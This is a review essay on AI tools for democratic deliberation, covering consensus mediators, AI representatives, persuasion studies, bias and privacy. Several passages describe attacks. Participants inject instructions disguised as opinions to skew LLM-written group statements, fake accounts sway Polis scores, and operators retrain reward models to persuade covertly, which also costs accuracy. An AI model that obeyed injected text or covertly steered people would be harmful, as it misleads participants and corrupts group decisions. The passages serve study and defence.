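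Later work has mostly supported the finding that better conversations need not change people's policy views. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) used a language model to vary the tone, reasoning and willingness to compromise in political messages, then studied how people in the US and UK replied. Together, the better versions made a high-quality reply about 1.6 to 2 times as likely and left people more open to other viewpoints, but did not change their political attitudes.

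In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the use of AI before a discussion rather than during it. They put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss a disputed policy, such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were only assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without a chatbot, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

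About 62% of the chatbot groups had a better discussion than the median video group. Before the discussion, chatbot users also reported a slightly better understanding of their opponents' reasons than participants in the other two conditions. This difference had largely disappeared by the end, perhaps because everyone had by then heard from real opponents. People's opinions changed by about the same total amount in all three conditions, but more of the change came before the group met for chatbot users.

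The same language model ran the chatbot and graded the discussions, so it may have given higher grades to the style of reasoning the chatbot encouraged. The researchers checked its grades against another model's and against human ratings of 108 messages, and found them reliable.

AI help doesn't always make people feel more heard. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to divide money among charities. The average rating for feeling heard was 4.5 without an AI facilitator and 4.4 with each of the two kinds tested. Dividing a donation is probably less heated than arguing about guns, so there may have been little for a facilitator to improve.

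### From five people to thousands

The Habermas Machine's good record with minorities may not hold when the group grows from five people to the million Honkela wanted to connect. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 written opinions about ten public questions and found that their summaries systematically under-represented minority views. These models wrote summaries directly, without a simulated election or a round of critiques, so the result doesn't show that the Habermas Machine would fail in the same way. It does suggest that pasting a thousand comments into an ordinary chatbot won't protect minorities as well as the Habermas Machine did.

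In the 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from a very large group could produce short, bland statements. They also point out that nobody can easily check whether a statement reflects 1,000 opinions or includes some that the model invented. Their most concrete proposal is to work in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then merge these statements in groups of ten, and merge the ten results into one. People could inspect the statements at every level.

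This is very similar to Honkela's plan for many small meetings that computers would join into one. With groups of ten at each level, a thousand people need three levels and a million need six. But the proposal is untested, and points can be lost at every level. If a table's statement leaves out a minority's point, that point won't reach the next level unless someone puts it back.

The assessment also identifies a problem with the reward model, which may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to express their views. Their simulated votes would then be wrong even if the count was fair. The researchers suggest letting people see and correct the predictions. They leave open whether participants would be honest once real decisions depended on the result, since someone could misstate an opinion to move the group statement closer to their real view.

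### AI representatives that take part for people

Even with a fast mediator, people still have to write opinions and read drafts. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website that removes most of that work. Each user has an AI representative, a program that interviews them and saves notes on their views. The representative then joins discussions on a schedule, often without the user's knowledge. It writes an opinion for the user, can propose a group statement and ranks all the proposals. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winner from these rankings and recalculates the result whenever something changes. By May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 discussions with 159 representatives.

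Of these systems, Habermolt comes closest to Honkela's machine, which would slowly learn how each person uses words. Both build a lasting model of a person from what that person says. But Habermolt's notes record what people think about issues, and it isn't designed to compare what two users mean by the same word. Honkela's machine was also supposed to help people while they talked to each other, whereas Habermolt's users are mostly absent from the discussion.

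The early results suggest the notes don't capture individuals very well. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions in a discussion were, on a scale where 1 means their vectors point the same way. Opinions that representatives wrote from saved notes scored 0.745 on average, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is tentative, but it looks as if the language model produced generic text where it lacked information about the user.

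Users could correct such mistakes, and a weekly email invited them to, but only 8 of the 91 users whose representatives ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. Correcting the notes changes only future opinions, and the old ones stay in the count until the user finds and edits each one.

The researchers also compared ten ways of producing a group statement and found a trade-off between representing everyone and being specific. Habermolt's own method represented everyone best, but two AI judges gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, though the judges' scores for how well its statements represented people differed widely. People can easily agree to a vague statement while understanding it differently, and Habermolt's users aren't present to ask one another what they mean.

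## Manipulation, whose values are modelled, and uniform opinion

On a site such as Habermolt, where programs write the opinions, one person with a thousand fake accounts would look much like a thousand citizens. Participants can also manipulate a discussion by writing text that misleads the language model, and operators can do so by steering the results or using the tool to persuade people.

### Manipulation by participants

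Fake accounts could be especially damaging in tools that protect minorities. Polis's consensus score multiplies the support in every opinion group, so a small block of accounts that vote alike can nearly veto a statement. Suppose 90% of a group of 80 and 90% of a group of 20 agree with a statement. The score is about 0.77. If someone adds 20 fake accounts that all disagree, and Polis treats them as a third group, the score drops to about 0.03, although overall support only falls from 90% to 75%. A simple vote count would resist this attack better, but it would also let the 80 outvote the 20. CMI's 2025 consultation in Yemen was harder to flood with fake participants because political parties nominated the participants, though this let the parties decide who took part.

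When a language model writes the group's statement, one participant may be able to manipulate it. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested prompt injection, in which someone submits an "opinion" that works as an instruction to the model. Such text can amplify one view, erase others or divert the statement to an irrelevant topic. Gudiño-Rosero had off-the-shelf language models write consensus statements from the questions and opinions in a 2023 UK deliberation experiment, with and without attacks. A separate program checked whether each statement took the same side as the human majority.

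The models were widely vulnerable. Attacks worked especially well when they sounded like rational instructions and when opinion was almost evenly split, which is when a group most needs a reliable mediator. Restricting access can't solve the problem, because these systems depend on text from citizens. The best defence combined a detector for injected instructions, a structured summary of each opinion and extra training. It made the statements much less likely to end up on the wrong side, but Gudiño-Rosero warns that better detectors may lead to more sophisticated attacks.

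The Habermas Machine might resist manipulation better than an off-the-shelf model. Its reward model predicts each person's ranking from that person's opinion, so one attacker should find it hard to change the predictions for everyone else, and people then rank drafts themselves. But the model that writes the 16 candidate drafts takes every opinion as input, so a single prompt injection could spoil all of them. Tessler and colleagues accept that some people may learn to manipulate the machine after using it repeatedly, and they call for researchers to attack it to find its weaknesses.

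### Steering by the operator

An operator can choose the questions, retrain the model or rewrite its instructions. Participants tended to see the Habermas Machine's statements as less biased than those of human mediators. Sætra warns in Communications of the ACM that people who believe a machine is neutral may examine its statements less critically, which would help a dishonest operator.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how much AI built to persuade could change political opinions. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults chatted for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers compared their opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive chat. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o,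 moved opinion by about 12 percentage points. About 36–42% of the effect of chats with GPT-4o remained a month later.

The researchers also compared different ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
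| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.5 |

Making the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with all the most persuasive settings would produce a 26.5-point shift in people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

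The reward model matters most for AI mediators, because the Habermas Machine uses one in much the same way. In the persuasion study, a model produced at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. The Habermas Machine picks from 16 statements using predicted agreement. An operator could therefore turn a mediator into a persuader by training the reward model towards a different goal, and participants might not notice. The operator wouldn't need to be a large company, since a reward model made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

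Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would sustain long political chats with an AI outside a paid study. That is a good reason not to expect such large effects in everyday life, but it applies less to deliberation platforms, which people join to discuss politics. The Habermas Machine carries less risk of manipulation than a chatbot because its users read short statements. In the study, conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. However, the models studied are now old, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI has overtaken even skilled human persuaders.

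Supporters of these tools propose safeguards. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends making AI help optional and transparent, limiting the power of influential accounts and having independent evaluators test each platform. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes linking every clause of a group statement to the contributions behind it. The system would rewrite the clause without one of those contributions to check whether that contribution had made a difference, and participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them. This would expose a clause that came from nobody's opinion. However, the plan is still a blueprint and a dishonest operator could falsify the links, so independent evaluation is the more important safeguard.

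### Privacy and emotions in Honkela's plan

Honkela's machine would give its operator more leverage over its users than any of these tools do, because it would store what people say and write and help them manage their emotions. "The loss of privacy is a disadvantage," he told the University of Helsinki. But he pointed out that people already let social media analyse them, and he expected the right incentives could solve the problem.

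Incentives might persuade people to join, but they wouldn't limit what an operator or a later government could do with the data. The machine would also record people who talked to its users but had never agreed to be recorded.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a small effect for tailored arguments, but this is only slightly reassuring. Their models had at most a person's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and nine facts such as age and party, which is very little compared with years of private messages. Gudiño-Rosero focused on modelling Swiss political parties rather than individual politicians because someone could use a model of a politician to manipulate that person, and Honkela's plan requires a model of every user.

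The emotional side of the Peace Machine may be less powerful than Honkela hoped. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Can AI bring peace to the Middle East?* (2024), the evidence that language models can interpret human emotions is weak. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, told the Bureau that even a program that detected outward signs of emotion would not know what someone felt inside. That would make a calming assistant less useful, but it could still do harm if, for example, an employer supplied one that treated every complaint about pay as anger to be soothed.

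GICA involves far less risk, because Aino and Ben can compare their ideas of fairness by each sharing one row of ratings, without handing over any messages. Most of the privacy problem comes from Honkela's wish for the machine to learn people's meanings automatically.

### Who sets the target and supplies the data

Even an honest operator has to decide what a tool should aim for. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine's designers built a narrow idea of democracy into it. They wrote sample questions, had a language model generate more and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. One sample question was whether it would be good to "further increase" taxes on corporations, and Palomo Hernández notes that "further" can imply that these taxes have already risen a lot. He thinks citizens should control the agenda themselves. But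 he accepts that groups could use the machine on their own questions, so this criticism applies more to the experiments than to the machine.

His objection to the machine's goal is harder to answer. The machine takes people's preferences as given and looks for a text that satisfies them, whereas he thinks deliberation should help people work out together what they ought to prefer. Participants can reconsider their views while writing critiques, but they do so alone. He also calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian, meaning it maximises the group's total satisfaction. This description fits the 2022 version, which could add up predicted scores, better than the 2024 version, which counts rankings.

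The people who supply the ratings also influence the result. Tessler and colleagues trained the Habermas Machine with 2,110 people from a UK recruitment platform, among whom over-65s were under-represented. It worked equally well with their representative UK sample, which is encouraging for use in Britain. However, its small reward model predicted preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model, mainly because the researchers had trained it on ratings for this task. Organisers in another country would therefore probably need to collect their own ratings.

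Models can also unintentionally represent some political views better than others. Gudiño-Rosero built models of Swiss lawmakers from their records and had them rate party press releases, then compared the results with ratings based on the same lawmakers' speeches. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the right-wing SVP. The gap may arise because conservative positions vary more, or because right-leaning politicians spend more time describing problems than demanding specific action. Gudiño-Rosero also couldn't rule out a bias in the models' original training data. A mediator with the same weakness would misread conservatives' preferences and miscount their simulated votes.

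Gaps in the data can leave one side of a war out of a model. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism describes Project Didi, an Israeli start-up whose software scans the news for moments when both sides in a conflict might accept a deal. Its founder said that language models worked better in Hebrew than in Arabic and that the company had collected less Palestinian news, so the Palestinian model was not yet in use. Under the theory behind the software, both sides must be ready for a deal at about the same time, so a model of Israeli opinion alone can't identify such a moment.

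Akord.ai, a chatbot about Sudan, has a different bias. Conflict Dynamics International, which developed it, favours power-sharing and trained it on 1,500 documents, focusing on past peace agreements. Critics told the Bureau that giving armed groups a share of power had encouraged others to fight for a place in negotiations. A chatbot trained on those agreements tends to recommend approaches that have already failed. The developers have published the training data and want feedback from Sudanese users, which at least lets outsiders find the bias.

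### Moral principles and human rights

Honkela saw part of this problem in *Tieteenalojen erilaiset lähestymistavat*, where he wrote that machine learning can't simply derive laws and moral principles from observing how people act. A system trained on who does the housework, for example, would learn who does it now, not who should do it. He didn't think traditional AI based on hand-written rules was enough either, because the relationship between rules and the world is too complex.

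The Habermas Machine learns from what people say they endorse rather than from how they behave, and its designers don't claim that it discovers moral truths. But an organiser who treats the most popular statement as the right answer makes a mistake very similar to the one Honkela warned about. Honkela hoped that AI would help to realise the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which sets a standard independent of the group's opinion. By that standard, a statement denying a minority the vote would be unacceptable even if everyone present endorsed it.

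This is a useful limit, but it doesn't settle most disputes about values. Under the Declaration, workers have a right to "just and favourable remuneration", but Aino and Ben would still disagree about what is just. They would need meaning negotiation to apply the standard that was supposed to guide the machine.

CMI offers more practical guidance. *AI in peacebuilding and mediation* (Giovanardi, 2025) lists its principles as local ownership, transparency, inclusive design and the use of AI alongside face-to-face work. Above all, the tools must not endanger people or contribute to surveillance, repression or manipulation. With two partner organisations, CMI planned two courses and a guide to responsible use. Its staff had already followed some of this advice in Yemen by correcting the software's categories by hand. The principles are a sensible basis for refusing a dangerous project, and they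 would rule out Honkela's listening machine in most war zones. They are harder to apply when they conflict, for instance when publishing the data behind a result would improve transparency but help a militia identify participants.

### Endorsing the same text

People may become more uniform by endorsing the same text, by changing their private views or by starting to write alike. Only the first is an explicit aim of AI mediators.

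Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, argues that a machine for generating consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement and people's autonomy. In Zaghouani's summary of Volpe's argument, Habermas didn't think people should organise deliberation around the goal of consensus. They only need to be open to agreement, since otherwise they would just be trying to impose their positions. Palomo Hernández adds that Habermas called consensus "unattainable" in 2022 and wanted every outcome to remain open to challenge. Some scholars read Habermas as making consensus the goal, and criticise him for it, but the objection doesn't depend on which reading is right. If a discussion succeeds only when it ends in agreement, people who discover that their positions are irreconcilable seem to have failed, even if they now understand each other perfectly.

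The usual reply is that people have to cooperate, but that requires less agreement than it seems to. *Who's Afraid of Adversariality?* (2020) describes the reasoning behind theories that make consensus the goal of argument: people can't act together unless they align their beliefs and intentions, and exchanging reasons is a good way to do it. But two villages can build an irrigation system together even if one wants higher profits and the other wants to protect the river. They need to agree on the plan, and perhaps on a fair way to choose it, but not on their reasons.

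Tessler and colleagues' idea of a statement that records both agreement and disagreement would answer much of Volpe's objection. Zaghouani would require every draft to name the unresolved conflicts of values. Minorities may also need firmer protection. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that their critiques had extra influence on the Habermas Machine's revised statements only on average, and proposes voting rules that would guarantee some protection.

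### Changing private views

People can endorse a text without changing their minds, but some participants in the Habermas Machine experiments did change theirs, and their views converged. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* criticises the designers for treating this convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked. Convergence alone is a poor measure, because good arguments and subtle pressure can both produce it.

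Tessler and colleagues report that participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view and often said they had learned about other people's. This is evidence against crude pressure, but people can't always tell what has influenced them. People who only read one another's opinions didn't converge, so the group statement seems to have brought the other participants' views closer together. It may have presented the arguments more clearly, or shown people which position was likely to win. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing some participants a summary of the arguments that didn't reveal how many people supported each side.

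Convergence is not an unavoidable result of AI help, since Argyle and colleagues' rephrasing assistant left people's views on guns unaffected.

### Writing alike

However, rephrasing tools carry the third risk. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks related to their cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort and made the Indian participants' writing more Western in both content and style. The study didn't test political discussion, but an assistant that rewrites messages during an argument could have the same effect. Habermolt's representatives already show something similar in their repeated opening phrase.

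This is a particular problem for Honkela, because his machine would learn what people mean from how they write. If Aino and Ben both let an assistant polish their messages, it might use "fairness" the same way in both. They would then seem to agree even though their ideas of fairness differed as much as before, and the polishing would have removed the evidence the Peace Machine needed to detect the difference. Ratings that people enter themselves, as in GICA, would avoid much of this problem.

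### Showing differences instead of drafting agreement

GICA also puts no pressure on people to endorse a shared text, since it maps their differences without moving them toward agreement. Polis falls in between, because it displays opinion groups but also ranks statements by how widely those groups accept them.

A map can still influence people. Someone who appears far from everyone else may feel odd and move closer, or may take pride in the distance and become more stubborn. Honkela's group didn't test for either effect.

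The larger difficulty comes when people who have seen the map have to decide something together. Aino and Ben have to settle on one way to divide the money in their contract, and Honkela's meeting of a million people would have to turn everyone's remarks into a single decision.
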